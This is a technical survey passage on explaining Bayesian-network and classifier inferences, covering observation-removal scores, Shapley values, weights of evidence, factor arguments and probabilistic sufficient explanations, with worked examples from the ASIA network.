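INSITE, a method that H. J. Suermondt developed in 1992, removes one observation from the full set and compares the posterior P with the posterior Q that remains. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P × ln(P / Q) over the values of the target. Kyrimi and colleagues also remove one observation at a time, but use the Hellinger distance:

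D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² )

Some researchers prefer the Hellinger distance to the KL divergence because it always lies between 0 and 1, while the KL divergence can be infinite when a probability is zero. For the patient without tuberculosis, removing the X-ray gives a KL divergence of 0.881 and a Hellinger distance of 0.405. Removing "no tuberculosis" gives 0.004 and 0.031. Both measures rank the X-ray higher, but its score is about 226 times as large as the other observation's on KL divergence and only 13 times as large on Hellinger distance, so these scores should not be read as shares of the conclusion.

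Neither measure has a sign, so both methods also check the direction of the change. A non-smoker with an abnormal X-ray has a 0.142 probability of lung cancer. Removing the X-ray lowers this to 0.01, and removing the non-smoking observation raises it to 0.489. Together, the two observations raised the probability from 0.055 to 0.142, so the X-ray supports the overall change and not smoking conflicts with it. Kyrimi and colleagues would call the X-ray "dominant", because removing it changes the posterior more than removing both observations does.

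An explanation method also needs a rule for which observations to mention. In INSITE, the user specifies what range of probabilities would make no practical difference. Kyrimi and colleagues wanted a method that a trauma team could use without such input, so theirs lowers its threshold until at least half of the observations count as significant. A doctor may then see trivial findings listed because the patient's other findings are trivial too.

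Removing an observation measures how much the conclusion depends on it, given all the others. This measure is misleading when one observation can substitute for another. If an X-ray is in the record twice, deleting either entry changes nothing, so both score zero, even though together they account for the entire rise from 0.055 to 0.489. Kyrimi and colleagues point out the same problem when any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect. In ASIA, a patient with both tuberculosis and lung cancer certainly has "tuberculosis or cancer", and removing either disease leaves that probability at 1. Removing sets of observations, which INSITE allows, would show that the two diseases are jointly decisive, but the number of sets doubles with every additional observation.

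BANTER, a tutoring program for Bayesian networks, scores each observation by comparing the prior with the posterior given that observation alone. These scores suit a student who asks what a finding would mean on its own. However, both copies of the X-ray receive a score, so the same evidence counts twice, and "no tuberculosis" receives none. Kyrimi and colleagues show how such scores ignore the other observations, using a target with two observed parents, A and B. B scores 0.14 when added alone, whatever the value of A. When B is instead removed and A is kept, B scores 0.11 if A is true and 0.23 if A is false.

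Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, are an average over every order in which the observations could have arrived:

φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ W(H : e_i | observations before e_i)

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n observations. In each order the weights add up to the same total, so the averages do too. Two interchangeable observations receive equal scores, and an observation that never changes anything receives zero. The computation does not need every order, because the weight of an observation depends only on which others came before it. But ten observations still have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have about a billion, so programs usually rely on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

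A Shapley value is an average, so it can describe a situation that never occurs. The X-ray provides no evidence of lung cancer in a patient known to have tuberculosis, and tuberculosis provides no evidence against cancer in a patient without an X-ray. Yet for the patient with confirmed tuberculosis, the X-ray has a Shapley value of 1.40 for lung cancer and tuberculosis has one of −1.40, because each value averages the observation's effects when it is considered first and second. A doctor could easily conclude that the X-ray still points towards cancer. Entering an observation more than once also splits its value between the copies. An X-ray entered three times has a Shapley value of 0.93 per entry, which makes it look less important than if it were entered once.

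SHAP, a widely used method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, applies Shapley values to the features of a trained model. A Bayesian network still has a definite posterior when an observation is missing, but most classifiers need a value for every feature. SHAP therefore has to replace the values of the features it leaves out, commonly with values from other examples. If it ignores how the features depend on each other, it may evaluate the classifier on combinations that never occur in the data.

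### Many classes and many features

Classifiers often use hundreds of features to choose between dozens of classes. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) points out that the usual log-likelihood ratio can only compare a hypothesis with its negation, and proposes a measure for several competing hypotheses.

Even with two hypotheses, the negation can combine several different possibilities. The X-ray's weight for lung cancer depends on how common tuberculosis is, though not on how common lung cancer is. If 10% of the clinic's patients had tuberculosis instead of 1%, the weight would fall from 2.80 to 1.92, because more of the patients without lung cancer would have abnormal X-rays. With a hundred diseases, the probability of an observation given "not flu" is an average over the ninety-nine others, so the weight for flu provides little information about any one of them.

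*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains a prediction by ruling out the alternative classes in stages. To explain a diagnosis of flu, the method might first compare viral with bacterial diseases, then flu with the other viral diseases. At each stage it reports the prior log-odds and the weight of every feature. Where no natural grouping exists, it picks the group of classes that contains the prediction and has the highest total weight, minus a penalty that grows as the group's size moves away from half the remaining classes. With k classes, this takes roughly log2 k stages.

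Suppose that 30% of patients have flu, 50% have a cold and 20% have a bacterial infection, and that fever occurs in 90%, 20% and 90% of them respectively. In the first stage, fever has a weight of −0.67 for a viral disease over a bacterial one, since most viral patients have colds. In the second stage, its weight for flu over a cold is 1.50. A single comparison of flu with everything else gives 0.81, which does not show that fever fails to distinguish flu from a bacterial infection.

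To keep the list of features short, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also combine them into groups, such as related symptoms or patches of an image. The general addition rule applies to groups as it does to single observations:

W(h over h′ : X) = Σ W(h over h′ : group i | groups 1 to i − 1)

They acknowledge that the order of the groups may affect the weights, and suggest ordering them by known independencies, by weight or at random. The bars on the chart add up to the right total, but a different order could produce different bars. The chart can also leave out weak evidence, and they quote Good's rule of thumb of an absolute weight of 2 as a cut-off. Under that rule, neither smoking nor "no tuberculosis" would appear in an explanation of a lung cancer diagnosis.

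Obtaining the likelihoods is harder. The formula needs P(group i | earlier groups, class), the probability of the features given the class, but most classifiers compute only the probability of the class given the features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to estimate the missing probabilities. They use the classifier's own predictions as the class labels because they want to explain the classifier, not the disease. If the second model treats features as independent within each class, the weights no longer depend on the order of the groups, but the model counts the evidence shared by correlated features more than once, as with the X-ray that the clerk entered twice.

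When the labels are the classifier's predictions and each prediction is a single class, no input labeled "flu" can also be labeled "cold", so the exact total weight for flu over a cold is infinite. The finite bars on the chart depend on how the second model smooths the boundary between the two classes. A user could at least check whether the prior plus the weights is close to the classifier's own log-odds.

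Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the estimates on a naive Bayes classifier whose true weights they knew. The estimates improved with more samples and worsened with more features. The second model was also naive Bayes, so the test excluded errors from wrongly assuming independence, as they acknowledge. They also measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. On all but one of the benchmark datasets, their weights were on average at least as close to the ideal as the scores from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input. But the classifier was again naive Bayes, which suits their method especially well. Ten machine learning practitioners later tried the method in a user study.

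Logistic regression can do without a second model only if its features are independent given the class. Its log-odds are already a sum of coefficients times feature values, but Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that each term can serve as the weight of its feature only under this assumption. Without the assumption, the classifier determines the total weight but not how to divide it among the features.

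### Scores that change from run to run

LIME draws random samples around the input, so two runs can rank the features differently. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of evidence to judge feature importance scores. The hypothesis is that a particular set of features is the relevant one, and the evidence is the results of repeated runs. The prior probability of a set of k features is 1/2^k, and the posterior is the proportion of runs that select exactly that set. If 45 of 50 runs select the same two features, the prior log-odds are −1.10 and the posterior log-odds are 2.20, so the weight of evidence is the difference, 3.30.

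They applied this to a classifier that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, with sex and passenger class as the expected set. LIME always selected these two features for 27 of the 50 passengers and produced a positive, finite weight for the other 23. SHAP gave the same result in every run for each passenger, so its weights were infinite, positive for 23 passengers and negative for 27. The negative weights are not necessarily mistakes, because the classifier may have relied more on age for some passengers even though sex and class mattered most overall.

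When there is no expected set of features, Conti and colleagues test each method against its own average. SHAP selected the same features in every run for all 50 examples in two of four datasets, while LIME did so for 0 to 11 examples per dataset. This measures only consistency, so a method that gave the same wrong answer every time would earn an infinite weight. A limited number of runs is also weak support for an infinite weight. The prior and posterior don't quite match either, because the prior counts every set that includes the k features, whereas a run counts towards the posterior only if it selects exactly those features. Conti and colleagues suggest that future versions could give credit for partial matches.

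### Testing the weights against outcomes

A number that a model produces by the right formula may still be wrong about the world. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) takes its test from a property that Good had noted. If w is a true weight of evidence, then

w = ln( P(w | H) / P(w | not H) )

so that a weight of 2, for instance, must occur e² or 7.4 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. The naive Bayes classifier with the duplicated X-ray fails. It reports a weight of 5.60 for 98% of patients with lung cancer and 5.97% of those without it, and the logarithm of that ratio is only 2.80.

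*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test. The researchers gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, followed by up to 16 results from other experiments. The models stated a probability after each result, and the change in log-odds was the weight they gave that result. The researchers then compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Their measure, β, is the change in the actual log-odds per unit of stated weight, so 1 is ideal and a lower value means the models overreacted.

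Every model overreacted to the observations. The open model Qwen3, when it answered without reasoning first, had a β of 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had higher β values, but still below the 0.89 that Qwen3 reached after training that rewarded accurate probabilities. Another version of Qwen3, trained as a classifier, made the most accurate forecasts overall with a β of 0.41, so a model can predict accurately without giving each observation the right weight.

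Igoe and colleagues also changed the order of the evidence. The weight of each observation can depend on the order, but the total weight of a fixed set should not, so any change in the final probability is an error. The classifier had a bias of 1.01 decibans towards early evidence, the largest among the trained versions.

Their other consistency test is more debatable. They paired a supporting result with a refuting one and expected their joint weight to equal the sum of their individual weights. The average discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, and training with a reward for accurate probabilities reduced it to less than 1. But probability theory requires this equality only if the two results are independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. In ASIA, an abnormal X-ray has a weight of 12.2 decibans for lung cancer and confirmed tuberculosis has a weight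 of 0, but their joint weight is 0. A correct calculation would therefore show a discrepancy of 12.2 decibans.

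## Following evidence through a Bayesian network step by step

A Shapley value shows how much an observation mattered for a conclusion, but not by what route. In ASIA, bronchitis makes shortness of breath more likely in two ways. It causes breathlessness directly, and it is also a sign of smoking, which raises the probability of lung cancer, another cause of breathlessness. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, points out that SHAP can detect that bronchitis is important here, but does not directly show which route matters more. The difference can matter to a doctor, who can discount only the route through smoking if she knows that the patient's bronchitis came from fumes at work.

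### Signs, chains and support graphs

The simplest way to report a route is to give only the direction of each step. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013; first published in 1990) asked people to think aloud about a puzzle. Harry starts sneezing at a new acquaintance's house, so he may be getting a cold or reacting to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, then hears a small dog bark. Most people found it easy to say that the paw prints make a cold less likely and that the barking makes it more likely again, and they hardly used numbers.

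Qualitative propagation imitates this reasoning. Every arrow has a plus sign if the parent makes the child more likely and a minus sign if it makes the child less likely, and the sign of a route is the product of the signs along it. Causes of a common effect need a separate rule. For two causes A and B of an observed effect C, the influence between them has the sign of

P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) − P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

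With an abnormal X-ray as the effect and tuberculosis and lung cancer as the causes, this is 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.98 × 0.98, which is negative, so one disease explains away the other. The sign can also be positive. If a fire needs both flammable material and an ignition source, then someone who sees smoke and finds flammable material should think an ignition source more likely.

For Harry, the barking is evidence of a dog. A dog would explain the paw prints, so a cat is less likely, which makes an allergy less likely too. A cold is then a more likely cause of the sneezing. The barking therefore raises the probability of a cold, because the two negative links in the path, from dog to cat and from allergy to cold, cancel.

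This trace is easy to follow but contains no magnitudes. With Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers, the probability of a cold is 0.52 after the sneezing, about 0.27 after the paw prints and 0.44 after the barking. The trace would read the same if the barking had raised the probability by only 0.01. Their scheme also covers only yes-or-no variables in networks without loops. When two routes connect the same variables, they may have opposite signs, and the signs alone don't show which route is stronger.

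Henrion and Druzdzel's program can also print the most probable stories that fit the observations. Given the sneezing, "cold and no cat" has a probability of 0.47, and "no cold, and a cat that causes an allergy" has a probability of 0.48. This method works in networks with loops and includes magnitudes. But like the most probable explanation, the stories describe what may have happened, not how evidence about one variable changed the probability of another.

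INSITE, which scores observations by removing them, also measures the chains of variables that link them to the target. As Kyrimi and colleagues describe it, the program lists the chains from each important observation and discards any chain with a variable that barely changes, since that variable seems to block the evidence. It then removes arrows from the remaining chains to measure how much each chain matters. BANTER gives a chain the score of its least affected variable and, among equally strong chains, prefers the shortest. Sevilla objects that such methods help little when chains interact. In the ASIA network, "no tuberculosis" affects the probability of lung cancer only when the X-ray result is also known, so two separate chains can't account for the findings' combined effect.

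To save time, Kyrimi and colleagues search only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Of these, the method keeps the unobserved variables that lie on an active route from the evidence. In their network for coagulopathy, a clotting disorder that can follow serious injury, the blanket has 11 variables. For one patient, the method kept two of them, the severity of tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. In the printed explanation, severe injury has become 230% more likely and a normal oxygen supply 26% more likely, and the observations for and against each change are listed. The explanation leaves out the last step, which is whether each change raised or lowered the risk of coagulopathy.

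They also acknowledge that in large networks the method misses important variables further from the target. This can happen even in ASIA. If a doctor enters an abnormal X-ray and asks about smoking, lung cancer is the only intermediate variable that qualifies, so the explanation would omit "tuberculosis or cancer", although all of the X-ray's evidence passes through it.

In *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016) convert a network into a support graph, a template for arguments about one target, because lawyers and judges are used to arguments. In their example, a motive makes it more likely that a suspect committed a crime, and a psychologist may report the motive. The suspect's DNA matches if the suspect committed the crime or has an identical twin, and otherwise has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The probability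 of guilt starts at 0.0345 and rises to 0.78 after a match. It then rises to 0.99997 if a twin is ruled out, or falls back to 0.0345 if a twin is found.

The algorithm works backwards from the target. A variable can receive support from a parent, a child or another parent of one of its children, so "crime" is supported by "motive", "DNA match" and "twin". The psychologist's report then supports "motive". At each step the algorithm keeps a list of forbidden variables, which stops a route from doubling back or going through a common effect. Without the list, a twin could support the DNA match and the match could support guilt, so having a twin would look like evidence of guilt. The direct link from "twin" to "crime" avoids this mistake.

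A support graph does not depend on the observations, so a court could reuse it when new evidence arrives. Networks that represent the same independencies have the same support graph even if some of their arrows point in different directions, which removes one source of confusion for newcomers. If the network has no loops, every variable appears exactly once in the support graph. With loops, the support graph can have up to n × 2^n nodes for n variables, although Timmer and colleagues expect far fewer in practice.

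The second phase uses the observations to turn the graph into arguments that can attack one another, and compares the arguments' strength using likelihood ratios. The method therefore needs yes-or-no variables. Sevilla and colleagues object that it produces a single argument without separating the effects of its premises, so a reader can't tell which observation or route contributed most.

### The effect of one inference step

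Sevilla's factor arguments are meant to show how strong each step is and which observations belong together. A factor argument is part of the factor graph, a graph in which variables alternate with probability tables. Its arrows start at observations, never form a cycle and end at a single target. Each table in the argument acts as a rule of inference that turns updates about some variables into an update about the next one.

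An update δ is a small factor with one number for each value of a variable. For an observation, it is 1 for the observed value and 0 for the others. The step effect of a table φ on the next variable Y is

step effect = ( Σ φ × Π δ ) / ( Σ φ )

where the product runs over the updates that enter the table within the argument, and both sums run over every variable in the table except Y. The numerator resembles a message in message passing. The denominator is what the table would contribute without any evidence, so dividing by it is supposed to leave only what the evidence adds. If several tables lead to the same variable, their step effects multiply.

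Consider again the patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis. The argument for lung cancer has two steps.

1. The X-ray table leads to "tuberculosis or cancer". The entries for an abnormal X-ray are 0.98 if "tuberculosis or cancer" is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the numerator is (0.98, 0.05). The denominator is (0.98 + 0.02, 0.05 + 0.95), or (1, 1). Rescaled to sum to 1, the effect is (0.9515, 0.0485).
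2. The table for the logical rule leads to lung cancer. Since the patient does not have tuberculosis, "tuberculosis or cancer" is true if the patient has lung cancer and false if not. The numerator is therefore (0.9515, 0.0485). The denominator is (2, 2), because the rule allows two combinations of the other variables in either case. The effect is again 0.9515 to 0.0485.

The strength of an argument is the logarithm of its effect on the chosen value, divided by its average effect on the other values. Here that is

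ln(0.9515 / 0.0485) = 2.98

which equals the exact weight of the two findings together and so leads to the correct posterior of 0.533.

If this patient also has bronchitis, there is a second argument. Bronchitis is twice as common among smokers, so the update for smoking is 2 to 1. The next step, from smoking to lung cancer, has a strength of 0.26, which again equals the exact weight. Adding both arguments to the prior gives 0.596, the correct posterior for all three findings.

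The second match depends on half of ASIA's patients being smokers, because the plain sums in the step effect treat all values of an unobserved variable as equally likely. The formula fails badly when the unobserved variable is tuberculosis, which is much rarer. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis test, the second step treats tuberculosis as having a probability of one half, although the network's prior for the disease is 0.0104. The strength falls to 0.64, compared with an exact weight of 2.80. Combined with the prior for lung cancer, it implies a 0.10 probability of that disease, while the correct figure is 0.489.

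Message passing avoids this error because the tuberculosis node sends its prior to the logical rule. A factor argument starts only from observations, so it never includes the prior of an unobserved side cause. Sevilla chose the definition "after some experimentation", and Sevilla and colleagues say it has no clear semantics.

If the network's structure blocks all influence between the observations in an argument and its target, the argument's strength is always 0.

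### Which observations belong in one argument

Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AND network. Let A and B be two fair coin tosses, and let C be true only if both land heads. The table for C has one row in which C is true and three in which it is false. If A lands heads, the true row and one of the three false rows remain, so the effect on C is 1/1 to 1/3, or 3 to 1. Multiplying this by the prior odds of C, which are 1 to 3, gives even posterior odds, which is correct. B landing heads has the same effect on its own.

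If both coins land heads, C is certain, and the effect of the joint argument is 1 to 0. Multiplying the two separate effects gives only 9 to 1, which, combined with the prior, would give C a probability of 0.75. A list of separate arguments cannot show that the two tosses together make C certain, so an explanation has to present them as a single argument.

Two arguments are independent if the product of their effects equals the effect of their union. That rule would merge arguments that interact only slightly, so Sevilla allows a tolerance. He measures the distance between the product and the effect of the union as the largest difference in log-odds that they imply for any value of the target. Arguments count as approximately independent if this distance is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in his ASIA and ALARM examples.

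By the definitions above, the direct route from bronchitis to shortness of breath has a strength of 1.22, and the route through smoking and lung cancer has a strength of 0.07. Their union has a strength of 1.26, which is 0.03 less than the sum of the separate strengths, 1.29. This difference is small enough to present the routes separately, and the second route is so weak that a short explanation could leave it out. The exact weight of bronchitis for shortness of breath is 1.69, so the formula understates the total here, but it probably ranks the routes correctly.

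The X-ray and "no tuberculosis" have separate strengths of 0.64 and 0 for lung cancer, and a joint strength of 2.98. The gap of 2.33 is far above the threshold, so the algorithm combines them. The exact weights are 2.80 and 0, and the interaction is only 0.18, which would fall below the threshold. The algorithm joins the two findings mainly because its formula underestimates the X-ray on its own, which makes the interaction look too large. Presenting them together is still sensible, since "no tuberculosis" is relevant to lung cancer only in combination with the X-ray.

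### Searching for the arguments

The complete algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It lists every path from an observation to the target that visits no node twice, and drops paths that pass through another observed variable.
2. It forms every combination of these paths and computes the effect of each combination as one argument.
3. It divides each combination into smaller arguments in every possible way. If the product of the smaller arguments' effects is close enough to the joint effect, the combination can be split. Otherwise the argument is "proper" and has to stay whole.
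4. It removes every argument that is part of a larger proper one and sorts the rest by strength.

A program would normally show only the strongest few. The search is guaranteed to examine every important interaction among the listed paths, but the computation it requires grows extremely fast. The number of paths can grow as the factorial of the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Ten paths have 1,023 combinations, and there are 115,975 ways to divide just the largest of these into groups. Storing effects already computed saves some work but does not change how the number of combinations grows.

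Sevilla and colleagues therefore limit both the length of a path and the number of paths in an argument. With ten paths and at most two per argument, there are 55 candidates. Limiting the combinations can leave dependent arguments in the final list, so the program then checks the list pair by pair and merges any two arguments that interact. The remaining arguments are pairwise independent, but larger groups may still interact, and some merged arguments may have been separable.

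Limiting the search can make the program miss a joint argument. Suppose D is true exactly when three fair coins, A, B and C, all land heads. Learning that one coin landed heads multiplies the odds of D by 7/3, and learning that two did multiplies them by 7. Treating those two coins as independent gives a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4, which differs from the joint effect by only 0.25 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of two paths, the program would therefore treat every pair as independent and never examine all three coins together. If all three landed heads, it would print three separate arguments that imply a probability of 0.645 for D, although D is certain, while the complete search would find the joint argument.

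In practice, limiting the number of paths seems less harmful than this example suggests. Sevilla and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between limits, although higher limits took considerably more computing time. They recommend a maximum of two paths. Short arguments also tended to be stronger and were more often proper, but the researchers preferred to limit the number of paths rather than their length. Even so, they consider the method practical only for networks of about 20 variables with a treewidth of 2, the same treewidth as ASIA. Treewidth depends on the size of the clusters that exact inference needs. Sevilla lists handling networks with more than 100 variables as a goal for faster algorithms.

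### From arguments to sentences

Once the program has selected an argument, it fills in templates to describe each step, starting with the observations. The template links a premise to a conclusion with "causes" if the step follows an arrow from cause to effect, or "is evidence that" if it runs from effect to cause. Vidal's proof trees lose this distinction by using "because" for both.

An adverb shows how large the update is. The labels apply to changes in log-odds:

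| Change in log-odds | Word |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | certainly |
| 1 to 10 | strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | weakly |
| Less than 0.1 | tenuously |

The direct form of the ASIA argument has three sentences. The first gives the two observations. According to the second, the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely. According to the third, this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer much more likely. In the user study of factor arguments, 25 participants compared explanations in this form with two alternatives.

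When a step involves two causes of a common effect, the program can also explain the step by contrast. It computes what the effect would have implied if the other cause were unknown, and compares that with the actual update. For this patient, the program's text includes the claims that lung cancer is usually present if "tuberculosis or cancer" is true, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes us "strongly more certain" of it. The first claim is correct, since 85% of such patients have lung cancer, but the second is misleading. After the X-ray, ruling out tuberculosis adds only 0.18 to the log-odds of lung cancer, which counts as "weakly" in the table above. A doctor who reads the second claim may think the tuberculosis test was decisive, when nearly all of the evidence came from the X-ray.

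The shortest form, the overview, states only the observations and the conclusion, for instance that we "infer" lung cancer from the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis. But an argument's effect leaves out the prior, and other arguments may support the opposite conclusion. If this patient does not smoke, the first argument still has a strength of 2.98, and a second argument, from not smoking, has a strength of −1.75. The program would produce two overviews, one for lung cancer and one for its absence, and neither would include the posterior, which is 0.165. Such an explanation should therefore show the prior and the posterior next to the arguments.

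Longer arguments become hard to read. In ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, Sevilla prints a seven-sentence argument that leads from four readings to a variable called SHUNT. Three of the sentences give reasons to think the breathing tube may be in the oesophagus, and another, beginning "All in all", combines them. Two of the three reasons use the same pair of readings. One leads directly from the readings to the tube's position, and the other goes through an intermediate conclusion that the tube is not kinked. Multiplying the effects of these steps may count the same readings twice, as happened when the clerk entered one X-ray twice.

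### How close the arguments come to the network's answer

If the arguments describe the network's reasoning, multiplying the prior by their effects should give roughly the right posterior. Sevilla tested this on 200 random queries for each of two networks, ASIA and ALARM, using message passing as the reference. For comparison, he measured the error of using the prior alone.

| Network | Estimate | Median error in probability | Mean error in probability | Error exceeded in 5% of queries | Mean error in log-odds |
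|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Arguments | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.278 | 1.28 |
| ASIA | Prior only | 0.055 | 0.172 | 0.870 | 1.49 |
| ALARM | Arguments | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.373 | 2.01 |
| ALARM | Prior only | 0.107 | 0.224 | 0.818 | 2.06 |

The arguments cut the mean error in probability by roughly half or more, mostly by avoiding very large mistakes. For a typical ASIA query, they are hardly more accurate than the prior. The log-odds errors in the last column are more troubling, because the program uses log-odds to measure the strength of arguments and choose its adverbs. On ALARM, the mean error in log-odds is almost as large as when the observations are ignored, and an error of 2 is enough to change "tenuously" to "strongly". Sevilla suggests that the shortcuts may be why the results on ALARM are less clear.

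Sevilla and colleagues later repeated the test on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries per network and at most two paths per argument. The mean error in probability was between 0.07 and 0.14. The rank correlation between the estimated and reference probabilities was at least 0.92 in every network, so queries with a high posterior nearly always received a high estimate too. Neither measure clearly worsened in larger networks. They conclude that the method is "qualitatively correct", which seems fair for the direction of the arguments but seems to overstate how accurately the method estimates the size of their effects.

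The correlation overstates how closely the arguments match message passing, because both calculations start from the same prior. Some outcomes are rare and others common, so the two sets of posteriors would be correlated across random queries even if the arguments contributed little. A fairer test would correlate the changes from prior to posterior. Message passing is also an imperfect reference, since it is approximate on networks with loops.

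When Sevilla and colleagues plotted the two sets of log-odds against each other, the estimates were too extreme overall, so the arguments tend to overstate the evidence. They leave explaining and correcting this to future work. Dividing every strength by a constant would not fix the method, because it understates the evidence in the example of the X-ray without a tuberculosis test. Including the priors of unobserved causes might help more, but the arguments would then contain unobserved premises, which the sentences would also have to explain.

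Even an exact decomposition might not match the explanation a person would give. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* collected explanations from experts as examples that machines might imitate. These explanations exposed limitations in the algorithms available at the time.

### Language models that supply the network

A language model could write more natural sentences than a template, but it could also add a reason that the network never used. *ANCHOR* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose the factors that bear on a yes-or-no question, then computes the probability from them with explicit Bayesian inference. The paper reports that this leaves a "traceable audit trail" and produces better calibrated probabilities with fewer "unknown" answers.

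Such a trail can be faithful to the inference and still mislead, because the language model also influences how the factors are grouped and which numbers they receive. The ANCHOR paper warns that biases and "hallucinated structures" may pass into the Bayesian model, and that fewer "unknown" answers can mean more confident mistakes. In ASIA, a doctor can check the 0.98 for an abnormal X-ray against medical records and dispute it. If a language model invented both the number and its arrow, every step of the explanation would follow correctly from an unsupported premise, though the explanation would at least show where to look for the error.

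## Which features are enough to fix a classifier's output

A random forest or a neural network takes in a list of features and returns a label. Its internal numbers are not probabilities of diseases or symptoms, so a doctor cannot dispute them as she could the tables in ASIA. Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use such models for high-stakes decisions, but where the models are in use, people still ask why they returned a particular label. One kind of explanation names a few features that are enough to fix the output.

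In the strict version, a sufficient reason for a classifier's output on an input x is a set S of features such that every input that agrees with x on S receives the same label. Because this guarantee allows no exceptions, S can be large. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine an approved loan application. Guaranteeing approval might take six conditions, including citizenship and years of employment. Two conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, might be enough if we accept that 2% of the applicants who meet them are refused.

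A probabilistic sufficient set allows such exceptions. For a classifier f and a threshold δ, the set S has to satisfy

P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input from some distribution. A Shapley value gives every feature a score, whereas a sufficient set gives a rule together with a limit on how often it fails.

### A majority vote of three features

Take a classifier that outputs the majority of three binary features, and an input where all three are 1. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time. If we fix feature 1 and draw the other two at random, the output changes only when both are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. One feature is therefore enough for any required probability δ up to 0.75. Fixing two features makes the output certain.

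If features 2 and 3 always disagree, exactly one of them is 1 and forms a majority with feature 1, so fixing feature 1 is enough even for δ = 1. But the input we are explaining could then never occur, so we instead assume that features 2 and 3 agree 2% of the time, with both at 1 in half of those cases. The table shows the probability that the output stays 1 under three distributions. In all of them, feature 1 is independent of the other two and each feature is 1 half the time.

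| Features 2 and 3 | Only feature 1 fixed | Only feature 2 fixed | Any two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Disagree 98% of the time | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Always agree | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier treats its three features alike, but the smallest explanation at δ = 0.95 changes with the input distribution: it is any two features in the top row, feature 1 in the middle row, and either feature 2 or feature 3 in the bottom row. "The output is 1 because feature 1 is 1" is therefore partly about the classifier and partly about the inputs it is likely to receive, and a user who isn't told the distribution can't separate the two.

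### One definition under several names

Several groups arrived at versions of this definition. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors, which are rules that nearly always keep the prediction the same. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) defines δ-relevant sets, which later work credits to Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues point out that relevant sets connect anchors with strict logical explanations. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) develops the same idea under another name. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck propose sufficient explanations that rely on a model of the data.

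| Version | Where the other features' values come from | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Every possible value counts | A small set with no exceptions |
| Anchor | Random changes near the input | A rule whose sampled success rate reaches δ |
| Relevant set | All combinations equally likely | The smallest set that reaches δ |
| Probabilistic abductive explanation | All combinations equally likely | A set that reaches δ and has no removable feature |
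| Sufficient explanation | A learned distribution, given the fixed features | The highest average prediction with at most k features |

Wang and colleagues maximise the average prediction rather than the probability of the same label. The label alone hides how confident the classifier is, since an output of 0.51 and one of 0.99 may both count as "yes". The average is also easier to compute for some pairs of classifier and data model, and it gives a lower bound on the probability of the same label:

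P(same label) > (average prediction − T) / (U − T)

Here T is the decision threshold and U is the highest possible prediction when the chosen features are fixed. If T is 0.5, U is 1 and the average prediction is 0.9, the label stays the same with probability above 0.8.

They compared their method with Anchors on images of handwritten 3s and 5s. Anchors had a target of 0.95, but under the learned distribution its explanations kept the label the same with an average probability of only 0.66. Sufficient explanations with the same number of pixels reached 0.86, and those with ten pixels reached 0.99. The comparison favours the newer method, because the Anchors target applied to its own random changes to the image and not to the learned distribution, but it still shows that a figure of 0.95 means little unless the distribution is specified. The two methods differed much less on census data with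 11 features, where Anchors reached 0.98 with two features on average and strict explanations needed 4.3.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches δ is complete for NP^PP, the same class as MAP in Bayesian networks. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves this for binary features with all combinations equally likely, and for any δ that is at least 1/2 and less than 1. The problem is hard because checking one set means counting how many completions keep the label, and there are exponentially many sets to check.

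In practice, sampling can replace exact counting. About 18,400 random completions are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But finding a small set of features remains hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within any reasonable factor of the smallest, even with some leeway in δ.

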